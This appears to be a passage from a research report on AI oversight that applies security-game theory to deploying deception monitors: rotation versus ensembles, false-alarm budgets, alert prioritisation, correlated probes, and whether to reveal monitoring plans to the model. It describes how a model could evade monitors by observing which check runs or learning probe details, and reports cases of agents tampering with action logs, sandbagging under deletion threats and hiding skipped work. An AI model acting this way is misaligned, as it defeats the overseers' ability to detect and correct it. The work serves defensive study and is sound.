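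No field result appears to have been published for either GUARDS or the DARMS screening plans, although later work sometimes gives a different impression. McCarthy's thesis lists the TSA among real-world deployments and field tests, but cites Brown and colleagues, who report only simulations. *GUARD* (2025), a benchmark for game-solving algorithms, cites the same paper when it credits security games with guiding the screening of more than 800 million air passengers a year. Brown and colleagues give roughly 800 million as the total number of passengers the TSA screens each year, by whatever method.

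## When should monitors run together, and when in rotation?

The plans in the last two sections mostly treat all checks as using the same resources and limit how many can run. But monitors differ greatly in how much computing time they need, and the people who examine alarms may run out of time well before computing capacity runs out. A developer without enough computing capacity to run all its monitors has to rotate them. If the monitors need very little computing time and reviewers are scarce, it should usually run every monitor on every transcript and randomise which alarms people examine.

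### Running costs

A language model used as a monitor has to read the transcript, so its computing time depends on its size and how much it reads. In 2025, Anthropic reported that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%. A monitor as capable as the model it checks could double those costs, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). A probe adds almost nothing to them, but Hollinsworth and colleagues use follow-up questions with their FIBS probes, which make the model process a few more words after every action.

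Developers can also combine a probe with a larger monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for detecting attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system adds less than a fortieth as much computation as a classifier that reads every exchange. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for a system published a year earlier.

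The table shows how much traffic a developer could check if it allows monitoring to add 5% to its computing. The last row combines figures from different systems, so it is only a rough guide.

| Monitor | Extra computing to check everything | Traffic checked for 5% extra |
|---|---|---|
| Model as large as the monitored one | 100% | 5% |
| Smaller model | 25% | 20% |
| Probe | Close to 0% | All |
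| Probe that passes 5.5% to the smaller model | About 1.4% | All |

Strong models can be hard to use as monitors because of the computing time they need and because their providers may block requests. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors for sabotage, the providers blocked so many requests that both did worse than the best open models.

A developer can also save compute by running a monitor on only some of the messages in a long transcript. On BashArena, for instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues had their Kimi K3 monitor score every fourth step. The risk of missing misconduct depends on how long it lasts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured this in transcripts of agents misused by attackers, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. The median was ten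 messages when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, but only two when a hidden instruction in an email or web page had hijacked the agent.

If a monitor judges each message on its own and has a one in four chance of reading any given message, it will read at least one message from a ten-message episode 94% of the time, but from a two-message episode only 44% of the time. Rotating monitors from message to message is therefore much safer against slow misconduct than against quick misconduct. A monitor that reads the whole transcript afterwards won't miss a short episode by skipping its messages, but it runs too late to stop an agent from sending out stolen data.

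### Adding up false alarms

Since probes take little compute, a developer might run one for each of the 16 types of deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, together they flag 14.9% of honest transcripts (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, the developer is left with nearly 15,000 flagged transcripts. Even if the probes catch every deception, fewer than one in a hundred of these transcripts is deceptive.

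Rotation reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make them more reliable. If the developer runs one of the 16 probes, picked at random, on each transcript, it gets about 1,000 alarms. Each deception has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked by the right probe, so if each probe catches only its own type, the developer finds about 6 of the 100 deceptions. If it instead runs all 16 probes and people examine a random 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, they find about 7. Running all 16 also shows which alarms have the highest scores and which transcripts set off several probes, so reviewers can do better than a random choice.

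Another option is to run all the probes with stricter thresholds. Keeping the combined false-positive rate at 1% would mean each probe could flag only about one honest transcript in 1,600. The developer would need about 16,000 honest transcripts to see ten false alarms from one probe, so these thresholds are hard to set accurately.

Stricter thresholds can also miss many more deceptive runs. The *AgentDecept* fabrication probe caught 56.8% of them when set to flag 2% of honest turns, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%. A developer who can tolerate alarms on 1% of honest turns would do better to apply the 2% threshold to a random half of the runs, which would catch 28.4%. The exact gain is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues had only 37 deceptive runs, but a developer can get any weighted average of two thresholds' results by choosing between them at random. Even cheap monitors may therefore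 be worth running on only part of the traffic if their detection rates fall steeply at strict thresholds.

### Choosing which alarms to examine

Suppose reviewer time is the limit in the running example. All three monitors run on 100,000 transcripts, each raises 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers can examine only 1,000 alarms in total. Assume also that reviewers recognise any real deception they see, and that real deceptions are too rare to affect the workload. The chance of catching a fabrication is now 80% times the share of fabrication alarms that reviewers examine. This share replaces coverage in the calculation, so the equal-loss rule gives the same plan. Reviewers should examine about 655 fabrication alarms and 345 omission alarms, chosen at random, and the worst-case harm is again 4.76.

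If the omission monitor raised 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, examining a given share of them would take twice as long. The best plan would then be to examine 592 fabrication alarms and 408 omission alarms. Reviewers would spend more time on omission alarms than before but cover only 20% of them, down from 34.5%, and the worst-case harm would rise to 5.27.

Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who look at patients' records without good reason. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, studied records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where auditing software can raise an alert if, for example, an employee opens the record of a patient with the same surname. Over five weekdays in 2016, 14,531 users opened records about 8.5 million times and set off 863,989 alerts, which is too many to examine. An employee who knows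 which alerts the hospital prioritises can pick a patient whose record sets off a lower-priority type.

In this model, an attack can set off several types of alert, and the number of false alerts varies at random. The defender randomly chooses the order in which to review the alert types, using fixed probabilities. Reviewers examine all the alerts of the first type, then move on to the next, until their time runs out. They catch an attack if they reach any of the alerts it caused. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which order the defender will choose.

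Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard. In a simple case, each type produces one alert and reviewers have time for k alerts. To catch every attack, the defender must find k types that together cover all the attacks, which is a well-known hard problem called set cover. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 24 with four types of alert to 5,040 with seven. Laszka and colleagues therefore use column generation:

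1. Start with a few orders and use linear programming to find the best probabilities for them.
2. Use the solution of the dual program, which gives each attack a weight, to look for a new order that would improve the plan. Build this order greedily by repeatedly adding whichever alert type helps most.
3. Add the new order and solve the program again, until the search finds no further improvement.

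The greedy step can miss the best order, but in random games with up to seven types of alert, its plans were close to the best possible. With seven types, the method took less than 17 seconds on average, compared with over nine minutes for a program that included every order. It also came very close to the optimum on the hospital data, which Laszka and colleagues had cut down to three departments and 12 patients so they could compute the exact answer.

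If reviewers have to finish one type of alert before starting the next, a type with many alerts can use up all their time. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore caps the time spent on each type. It also models many potential attackers, who face a penalty if caught and may decide not to attack. Its method starts with caps so high that they have no effect, then lowers them as long as this reduces the auditor's loss. In a small test with four types of alert, the method came within 1% of the best result on average after trying about 2.5% of the possible caps. At every budget, the best plan mixed only four of the 24 possible orders.

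Yan and colleagues then tested their plan on hospital data from 28 working days in 2017, with seven types of alert and an average of about 420 alerts a day. It did better than random orders, random caps, and a fixed rule that examines the most harmful type first. The fixed rule tended to do very poorly because attackers could predict it. An AI developer might easily adopt the same rule by having reviewers always start with the most serious alarms.

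When there was time for 90 or more audits a day, Yan and colleagues' plan deterred every simulated employee from snooping. But the researchers chose the rewards and penalties themselves, so a real hospital might need many more or many fewer audits. The fixed rule also did poorly on a set of 1,000 German credit applications.

Both methods set their probabilities before the alerts arrive, so they can't adjust to an unusually long or short queue. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2020) trains one neural network to choose alerts after seeing the queue and another to choose attacks. Each network learns the best reply to the other side's current mixture of policies. A linear program then computes a new mixture for each side, and the process repeats until neither side gains much from a new policy. This took fewer than 15 rounds in the paper's experiments.

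On credit card fraud, the new method typically reduced the defender's loss by at least 25% compared with the alternatives. The two earlier methods sometimes did worse than dividing the reviews evenly among alert types. When the simulated attacker followed a simple greedy rule, Yan and colleagues' method did 7% better than the new one, but an attacker who planned more carefully could make its results nearly 21% worse.

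Tong and colleagues also suggest examining every alert of a type that normal activity almost never triggers, a rule that needs no neural network. Such alerts take little of the reviewers' time. If a developer's fabrication monitor raised only ten alarms in a week, reviewers could examine all ten and spend the rest of their time on other alarms.

### Sending suspicious answers to better reviewers

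A cheap monitor can also select cases for a more expensive check, as the probe does in the two-stage system described above. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea during training. In preference learning, a labeller compares a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind the labeller prefers. If the labeller believes a lie, training rewards lying. The paper's method, SOLiD, runs a linear probe on every answer, then sends flagged answers to an expensive, trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one.

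The researchers simulated both labellers. The cheap one preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the trusted one preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time. The researchers set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model were lies that the probe missed, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The result for the largest model comes from a single training run.

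The 34% and 14% are far above 1% because they refer to answers that the trained models wrote themselves, whereas the 99% refers to lies that people or other models had written in advance. Still, at the highest detection rates, the larger models told fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than before it. A cheaper version, which rejected every flagged answer without using the trusted labeller, did about as well.

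The savings depend on the false-positive rate. With the probe set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. When they trained the probe on other collections of lies, these rates rose to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. If most answers are honest, the trusted labeller has to read roughly the same share of all answers, so the method saves nearly all of the labeller's work at 0.3% but only about a third at 67%.

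Training a model with a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), some models learned to do this and deceived in over 85% of cases. With the same training algorithm, models became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close enough to their starting point.

A strategic model can also favour kinds of deception that the cheap monitor often misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap probe passes 90% of fabrications but only 20% of omissions to a second monitor, which catches 80% of those it reads. Together they catch 72% of fabrications and 16% of omissions, so the model is more likely to escape detection by omitting information. If the second monitor also reads a random 5% of the other transcripts, the detection rate for omissions rises only to about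 19%. The random sample still shows the developer what the probe is missing, but a second cheap probe, designed to detect omissions, would protect against them much better.

### Adding a generalist

In the running example, suppose the developer also has a generalist monitor that catches 40% of every form of deception and uses as much of the budget as each of the others. With one check per transcript, running the generalist every time gives a worst-case harm of 6, which is no better than always checking for fabrication. A mixture of the two gives a much lower worst-case harm.

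| | Coverage without generalist | Coverage with generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication monitor | 65.5% | 37.5% |
| Omission monitor | 34.5% | 0% |
| Underperformance monitor | 0% | 0% |
| Generalist | – | 62.5% |
| Worst-case harm | 4.76 | 4.5 |

Under the new plan, the detection rate for fabrications is 0.375 × 80% + 0.625 × 40% = 55%, and for omissions it is 0.625 × 40% = 25%. Fabrications and omissions each do 4.5 units of expected harm, and underperformance does 3.

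The plan excludes the omission monitor, even though it catches more omissions than the generalist does. The generalist also catches fabrications, so the developer needs fewer separate checks for them. In the dual program, the model's best mix of deceptions is 37.5% fabrications and 62.5% omissions. Against that mix, running either the fabrication monitor or the generalist on every transcript would prevent 3 units of harm per deception, compared with 2.25 for the omission monitor. The omission monitor would have to catch more than 80% of omissions to be included.

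By the same calculation, a generalist monitor that uses as much of the budget as each of the other monitors is worth adding only if it catches more than about 34% of each form of deception. If it catches 40%, it stops being worth including when it uses over a sixth more of the budget than each of the others. A broad language model would use far more than that, so it might not be worth running in rotation with good probes when compute is the only limit. But if the probes use almost no compute, the developer can run all of them and use the rest of the budget for the language model.

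The range of problems a monitor can detect may depend partly on what it examines. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors which judged an agent's actions had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on two kinds of misuse. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, little better than guessing, when a hidden instruction had hijacked the agent. These agents were being misused, not deceiving anyone on their own initiative, but a developer could apply the same idea to deception by asking a monitor to compare an agent's report with what it did.

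### Monitors that miss the same cases

Adding a monitor helps only if it catches deceptions that the others miss. Suppose all three specialised monitors in the running example always run. Omission is then the form of deception with the highest expected harm, at 2.4 units. The developer then adds the generalist on a random 20% of transcripts. If the generalist's mistakes are independent of those of the specialised monitor for omissions, the expected harm from omission falls to 2.21. If the generalist catches only omissions that the specialised monitor already catches, the harm stays at 2.4. If it catches only omissions that the specialised monitor misses, the harm falls to 1.92.

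For two monitors with the same detection rate d, let ρ be the correlation between their results on deceptive transcripts, scoring each result as 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. The probability that at least one catches a deception is

1 − (1 − d)² − ρ × d × (1 − d)

If two monitors each catch 60% of deceptions and do so independently, together they catch 84%. If their detections have a correlation of 0.53, they catch 71%. At a correlation of 0.85 they catch 64%, four percentage points more than one monitor alone.

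Natarajan and colleagues found similar correlations among their typed probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They ran every probe on all their test transcripts, calculated the correlation between each pair of probes' scores, and grouped the probes with similar patterns.

| Probes in the group | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
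| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | – |
| Seven control probes for behaviour such as jokes and role-play | 0.47 to 0.84 |

Excluding the control probes, which are for behaviour that isn't deceptive, the 16 deception probes form four groups. A developer could start with one probe from each group. At a false-positive rate of 1% each, four independent probes would flag 3.9% of honest transcripts, compared with 14.9% for 16. Similar probes tend to make the same mistakes, so the full set would probably raise fewer false alarms than 16 independent probes, but it would also catch fewer additional deceptions.

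The case for keeping only one probe is strongest in the group with a correlation of 0.85. In the group that contains overt lies and partial truths, the correlation is 0.53, so the probes can still disagree often. The correlations cover honest and deceptive transcripts together, so they don't measure how often two probes miss the same deception at a strict threshold. They also all come from one layer of one small model. Before dropping a probe, a developer should count how many known deceptions only that probe catches.

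Monitors that use different methods can still fail together. Three of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested all performed worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. A developer who combined the three would therefore have had less protection than their separate results on prompted lies suggested.

The most promising combinations pair monitors that use different kinds of information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up complementary signals, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a system that sends the cases where a probe is least certain to a language model and averages the two scores. This beat either monitor alone at various computing budgets. Adding a small language model improved the results even when that model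 did worse than the probe. Neither system was designed to detect deception, though, and a model could still evade the second one by finding lies that the probe confidently rates as harmless.

### Fixed and randomised ensembles

Researchers in adversarial machine learning have studied whether it is better to combine classifiers or switch between them at random. They usually consider an attacker who makes small changes to an input, such as a picture, to make a classifier mislabel it. A fixed ensemble runs several classifiers on every input and combines their answers. A randomised ensemble runs one classifier, chosen at random for each input, which is similar to rotating monitors.

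*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) uses a Stackelberg game to calculate how often to use each classifier. The paper also introduces a measure called differential immunity, which is high when an attack that fools one classifier fails against others. On several image datasets, switching between classifiers at random reduced errors on altered images, but it can't help if the same alteration fools every classifier.

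The same limit applies to monitors. Suppose a model can word a lie to evade either of two monitors but not both at once. Rotating them equally catches half of its lies, while running both catches all of them. If the model can evade both at once, neither plan catches any. Differential immunity therefore helps at least as much when monitors run together as when they rotate, so the only reasons to rotate are to save computing time or reduce false alarms.

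Two papers reach different conclusions about whether randomising helps, under different assumptions about the attacker. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a randomised classifier can beat any deterministic one when the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) proves that for any randomised yes-or-no classifier, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

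The reasoning behind the 2023 result suggests an alternative to picking one monitor at random. The developer could give each monitor a weight equal to its chance of being picked, run them all, and raise an alarm if the combined weight of those that flag the transcript passes a fixed threshold. Random picking flags a transcript with probability equal to that combined weight. Its error rate is therefore the average of the error rates for all possible thresholds, so at least one fixed threshold does no worse. But this rule requires running every monitor, which removes the main saving from rotation. The argument also assumes a fixed mix of cases. If the model can choose its form of deception, a random mixture of rules may still be better, just as random orders beat a fixed order in the hospital study.

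Later experiments raised doubts about some of the reported benefits. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the standard attacks were poorly suited to randomised ensembles and made them look safer than they were. Under a better attack, these ensembles were more vulnerable than a single classifier trained on altered inputs. A developer who tests a rotation of monitors should therefore use an attacker that knows the whole set and looks for lies that evade as many of them as possible.

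## Should the model know how it is watched?

The plans so far assume that the model knows how often each monitor runs (the coverages) but not which monitor will run on a particular transcript (the draw). Knowing the coverages gives the model no advantage against a minimax plan, but if it also knows the draw, random checking can be worse than a fixed rule.

### Knowing the odds

Under the equal-loss plan for the running example (65.5% of checks for fabrication and 34.5% for omission), even a model that has read the plan can cause at most 4.76 units of expected harm. Keeping the percentages secret therefore doesn't lower this limit.

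Secrecy can still help if the model has a false belief about the monitors. Suppose it thinks every transcript gets a fabrication check, so it always omits information instead. A developer who knew this could run the omission monitor every time and cut the harm to 2.4 units. But if the model found out, it would fabricate and do the full 10 units of harm. A similar mistake held back the OpenAI agents that feared a nonexistent scorer, and a single test submission could have corrected it.

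Coverages are also hard to keep secret. Companies publish some of their monitoring rates, and later models may train on those documents. A model that could see which monitor had run on 100 past transcripts could usually estimate a coverage of 65.5% to within about nine percentage points. Kim and colleagues, writing about people who corrupt training data, consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know the whole auditing policy, but think attackers can often learn parts of it. They still recommend designing for an attacker who knows all of it, to be conservative. In a zero-sum game, this assumption doesn't weaken the guarantee.

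### Knowing the draw

If the model can see which monitor is active, it omits information when it sees the fabrication monitor and fabricates when it sees the omission monitor. The expected harm is 0.655 × 6 + 0.345 × 10 = 7.38. Always running the fabrication monitor would limit the harm to 6, so randomising is worse than not randomising when the model can see which monitor was chosen. If the model sees the choice on only some transcripts, the equal-loss plan remains best until that share reaches about 47%. Above that, always running the fabrication monitor is best.

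*Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) calls these situations visible and hidden choice, and notes that an attacker can sometimes infer a hidden choice from its effects. A monitor that blocks an action or questions the model during a task is plainly visible. The model might detect other monitors from a delay before each action.

A leak about whether one target is guarded can also reveal whether others are. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender scores 1 if it is guarded and −2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the scores are 2 and −1. Guarding each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-third of the time gives the defender an average score of 0, whichever target is attacked. The table shows what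 happens if the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded.

| Schedule | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time, and 3 and 4 otherwise | −1.33 |
| Mix all six pairs of targets, with the same coverage of each target | −0.89 |
| Always guard target 1, and put the other guard at target 2 (56%), 3 (22%) or 4 (22%) | −0.33 |

Under the first schedule, one look at target 1 reveals where both guards are. The second has the same coverages, but the attacker learns less from the look. Under the third, which is the best possible, the attacker learns nothing because target 1 always has a guard.

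Xu and colleagues prove that a step in the usual method for finding the best schedule is NP-hard when any target may leak, but easy when only a few can. In simulated games with 20 targets and ten guards, the best schedules avoided about half the loss that a leak caused under standard schedules. When any target could leak, mixing as many different schedules as possible did almost as well.

The same reasoning applies when several monitors can run on one transcript. With 1.5 checks per transcript in the running example, the worst-case harm was 3.78, whichever monitors the developer paired. If the model can tell whether the fabrication monitor is running, the same coverages lead to a harm of about 5.1 when the omission monitor runs mostly alongside the fabrication monitor, and about 5.5 when it runs while the fabrication monitor is off. Running the fabrication monitor every time and using the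 remaining half-check for omission limits the harm to 4.2. A developer with a visible monitor should therefore consider running it all the time, and randomise the hidden ones.

### Choosing the check after the work

A developer can let the model finish, store the transcript and only then draw the random number that decides how to check it, so the model can't see the result while it is working. A police patrol can't wait in this way, because an officer has to be at one terminal or another when the attacker arrives. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about corrupted training data, where the attacker has to act before the audit.

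This works only if the model can't predict the draw, as it might if the developer computed the "random" number from the task's name. The log also has to be complete and inaccessible to the model, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the record of their own actions.

Most kinds of monitor can run after a session ends. A developer who keeps the model's weights can feed the stored transcript back through the model, recompute its activations and apply a probe. The developer can ask follow-up questions in the same way, and the original session will contain no sign of them.

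For irreversible actions such as deleting a database, the developer still needs a monitor that runs before the action takes effect. The model may detect this monitor, which is another reason to run it on every such action instead of a random sample.

Stored logs also let the developer check old work with new detectors, which a model can't easily plan around because they don't exist yet when it does the work. The equal-loss plan catches only about 21% of omissions at first. If the developer later builds a monitor that catches 90% of omissions and runs it on every stored transcript, the total rises to 92%, assuming the two monitors' misses are independent. Late detection doesn't undo the harm, but it lets the developer correct decisions that relied on the false reports and learn which forms of deception its earlier monitors missed.

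Anthropic's search of its archives for break-ins was a check of this kind, but the first pass flagged far more transcripts than people could read. Privacy rules or customer contracts may also require a developer to delete logs before better detectors are available.

### Attackers who have seen only a few draws

An attacker may know the odds only roughly. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's plan, observes a fixed number of draws from that plan, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and attacks the target that then looks best.

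Watching the defender for longer can leave the attacker worse off. In one example, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99, the defender has one guard, and the attacker initially thinks every plan equally likely. After one observation, the attacker goes for the target that had no guard, so the defender has to protect both about equally and loses 0.497 on average. After two observations, the attacker may have seen the guard once at each target, and will then choose the slightly more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.469.

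An and colleagues also compared plans in random games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker watched five draws, a plan designed for exactly five beat the standard Stackelberg plan by 36 points. Overestimating the number of draws did less harm than underestimating it. A defender who planned for ten draws against an attacker who watched one lost 21 points compared with the right plan. A defender who planned for one draw against an attacker who watched ten lost 41, more than the 26 lost by using the Stackelberg plan in the same situation.

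The large gains depend on an attacker who learns slowly. In the default set-up, the attacker's initial belief that all targets had equal protection counted for as much as 55 observations, so ten real observations changed it little. The defender also knew this initial belief, which an AI developer rarely would. Many copies of a model may also learn faster by sharing what they see or training on the same documents. As the number of observations grows, the best plan approaches the Stackelberg plan, so a developer gives up little by using the Stackelberg plan against a well-informed model.

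### Penalties and an honest option

In the zero-sum version of the running example, the model always deceives because detection only takes away its gain. Suppose instead that honesty is worth 0 to the model, undetected deception of form i is worth vᵢ, and detected deception incurs a penalty c. If p is the probability of detection, the model's expected gain from deceiving is (1 − p) × vᵢ − p × c. Honesty is at least as good when

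p ≥ vᵢ / (vᵢ + c)

Taking the old harm figures as the model's gains, a penalty of 10 gives these thresholds:

| | Detection needed | Coverage needed | Detection at full coverage | Smallest penalty that can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 50% | 62.5% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Omission | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60% | 4 |
| Underperformance | 28.6% | 57.1% | 50% | 4 |

The three coverages add up to 1.82 checks per transcript. With a penalty of 20, the developer would need only 1.13, and with a penalty of about 23.6, one check would be enough.

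A penalty of 2 is too small to deter deception, however large the monitoring budget. Deterring fabrication would require a detection rate of 83%, but the fabrication monitor catches only 80% even when it runs on every transcript. The monitors for the other two forms also fall short of the 75% and 67% they would need. Making the model honest would then require better monitors or a larger penalty.

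The value of extra checks also changes. In the zero-sum game, each addition to the budget helped less than the one before. With a penalty of 10 and the same coverages on every task, the model still deceives when the budget is just below 1.82 checks, and does at least 2.86 units of harm each time. A small increase in the budget then reduces this harm to zero.

False alarms raise the thresholds, because an honest model is sometimes penalised too. If an honest transcript is penalised with probability f, the required detection rate becomes (vᵢ + f × c) / (vᵢ + c). With c = 10, the threshold for fabrication rises from 50% to 50.5% if f = 1%, and to 55% if f = 10%.

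It isn't obvious what could count as a penalty for a model. Rejecting the deceptive work removes the gain but adds no loss, so c = 0 and the required detection rate is 100%. A developer could also withdraw the model's permissions, retrain it or replace it, but this deters only a model that acts as if it valued what it would lose.

Some tests suggest that models respond to threats of this kind, though not always in the intended way. The chess model that faced deletion if its rating rose too high began to play badly. The agent skipped part of its task and hid the fact after reading that its future eligibility was at risk. Neither threat was a penalty for deception. A developer who threatens to replace a model for poor work gives it more to gain from concealing poor work, which raises vᵢ instead of c.

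The penalty is more literal in training. If undetected deception of form i earns a reward of vᵢ and detected deception earns −c, training favours honesty over that form once the chance of detecting it passes the same threshold. The model doesn't have to foresee the penalty or care about it, and the developer can choose c. But training also reinforces any form of deception whose chance of detection stays below its threshold, as when OpenAI's model learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

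A reward can deter deception, as a penalty can. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. Suppose the model receives r whenever no monitor catches it deceiving. A deceptive model that gets caught loses both r and c, so the threshold falls to vᵢ / (vᵢ + r + c). A reward of 8 with a penalty of 2 therefore deters as well as a penalty of 10 alone. However, what a model would accept as a reward is just as uncertain.

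### When announcing the policy helps

A penalty deters a calculating model only if the model expects it, so the developer has a reason to announce the policy. In theory, a leader (here, the developer) who can announce a plan does at least as well as one who can't, because the leader could always announce the plan it would have used in secret. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to find the best plan to announce in a two-player game. For each option open to the follower (here, the model), a linear program finds the leader's best plan among those that make the follower choose that option. The leader then picks the best of these plans.

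In the running example, the model's options are the three forms of deception and honesty. With a penalty of 10 and one check per transcript, honesty is out of reach, and the best plan is the following:

| | Fabrication | Omission | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.9% | 34.9% | 19.2% |
| Model's expected gain | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Developer's expected harm | 6.33 | 4.75 | 3.62 |

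The model gains equally from all three forms of deception, so a developer who announces the monitoring plan can steer the model towards underperformance by checking slightly more for the other two. This keeps the harm close to 3.62. If the model can't see the plan, it mixes all three forms in the Nash equilibrium, and the average harm is 4.34.

The coverages are practically the same in both cases, as they are in many security games. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) considered a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. They proved that the best plan to announce is also a Nash equilibrium plan if the attacker strikes one target and every guard is free to cover fewer targets than the maximum. The defender can then use the same plan in either case. Without the condition on guards, the result failed in fewer than 6% of the random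 ten-target games they tested.

The result fails much more often when the attacker can attack several targets at once, as a model does when it fabricates one claim and omits another in the same report. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. An attack on target 1 gives the defender a very low payoff with or without a guard (−10 or −11). An attack on either of the other targets gives 0 with a guard and −3 without.

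If the attacker can see the plan, the defender should guard target 1 about two-thirds of the time. This steers both attacks to the other targets, and the defender loses about 5 in total. If the attacker can't see the plan, it hits target 1 anyway, and a guard there makes little difference. The defender should then guard only the other two targets, with an expected loss of 12.5. Using the first plan in this case would lose about 12.8, so in this example the defender risks little by assuming the attacker can see the plan.

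Telling a model how likely it is to be watched is different from telling it where the monitors are. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to study whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover. It concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard.

Suppose a town has ten roads, and a 25% chance of meeting the police is enough to stop drivers from speeding. With two officers in secret locations, the chance on each road is only 20%, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the locations would stop speeding on two roads. With three officers, the chance is 30%, so secrecy stops speeding on all ten roads, while an announcement would stop it on only three.

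A similar argument can justify crackdowns, which are short periods of intensive policing. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best policy for several police objectives, and reports support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

A developer with one check per transcript and a penalty of 10 could do something similar by telling the model which tasks it will watch closely:

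| | Fabrication coverage | Omission coverage | Underperformance coverage | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely watched tasks (about a third) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 57.1% | Honesty |
| Other tasks | 37.5% | 20.8% | 0% | Underperformance |
| Average | 45.9% | 34.9% | 19.2% | |

Slightly more coverage than this would break the model's ties in the developer's favour. Telling the model which tasks are in the closely watched third lowers the average harm from 3.62 to about 2.65, with the same number of checks of each kind as before. The developer could also reserve that third for the tasks where deception would do the most damage. Without a penalty, the announcement could not reduce the harm, because no amount of checking would make the model prefer honesty.

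A developer can also announce one part of its policy and hide another. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies defenders who commit publicly to a plan but disguise some of their resources. For AI monitoring, the most important thing to hide may be how each detector works. The calculations above treat detection rates as fixed, but a model with access to the exact details of a probe or a monitor's prompt might learn to word its lies to avoid detection. If this halved the fabrication monitor's detection rate in the zero-sum example, the worst-case harm would rise from 4.76 to 6 even under the best new plan. A developer could publish the coverages and the penalties, but keep the probes' weights, the monitors' prompts and the follow-up questions out of anything the model might read or train on.

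## What if the defender has misjudged the model or the monitors?

In the running example, the equal-loss plan limits harm to 4.76 units only if the monitors catch as much as the developer thinks and the list of forms of deception is complete. When the game isn't zero-sum, the developer also has to know what the model gains from each form and how reliably it picks the best one. A developer could easily be wrong about any of these.

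### Wrong detection rates

Developers often have to estimate detection rates from very few cases. For example, the *AgentDecept* fabrication probe's detection rate of 18.9% comes from only 37 deceptive runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 34%. That interval accounts only for chance. The error can be larger if the deployed model lies for different reasons than the tested models did, such as because of its training instead of a prompt.

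If the omission monitor catches 20% of omissions instead of the assumed 60%, an omission under the equal-loss plan does 6 × (1 − 0.345 × 0.2) = 5.59 units of expected harm. A developer who had known the true rate would have moved some checks from fabrication to omission and limited the harm to 5.48.

Robust optimisation means choosing the plan that does best under the worst values the developer considers possible. Here those are the lowest detection rates, so the developer can put them into the linear program. If the true rates are higher, the harm will be no greater than the plan allowed for, but it may be greater than under a plan based on the true rates.

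| Plan | Coverage (fabrication, omission) | Harm if the omission monitor catches 60% | Harm if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
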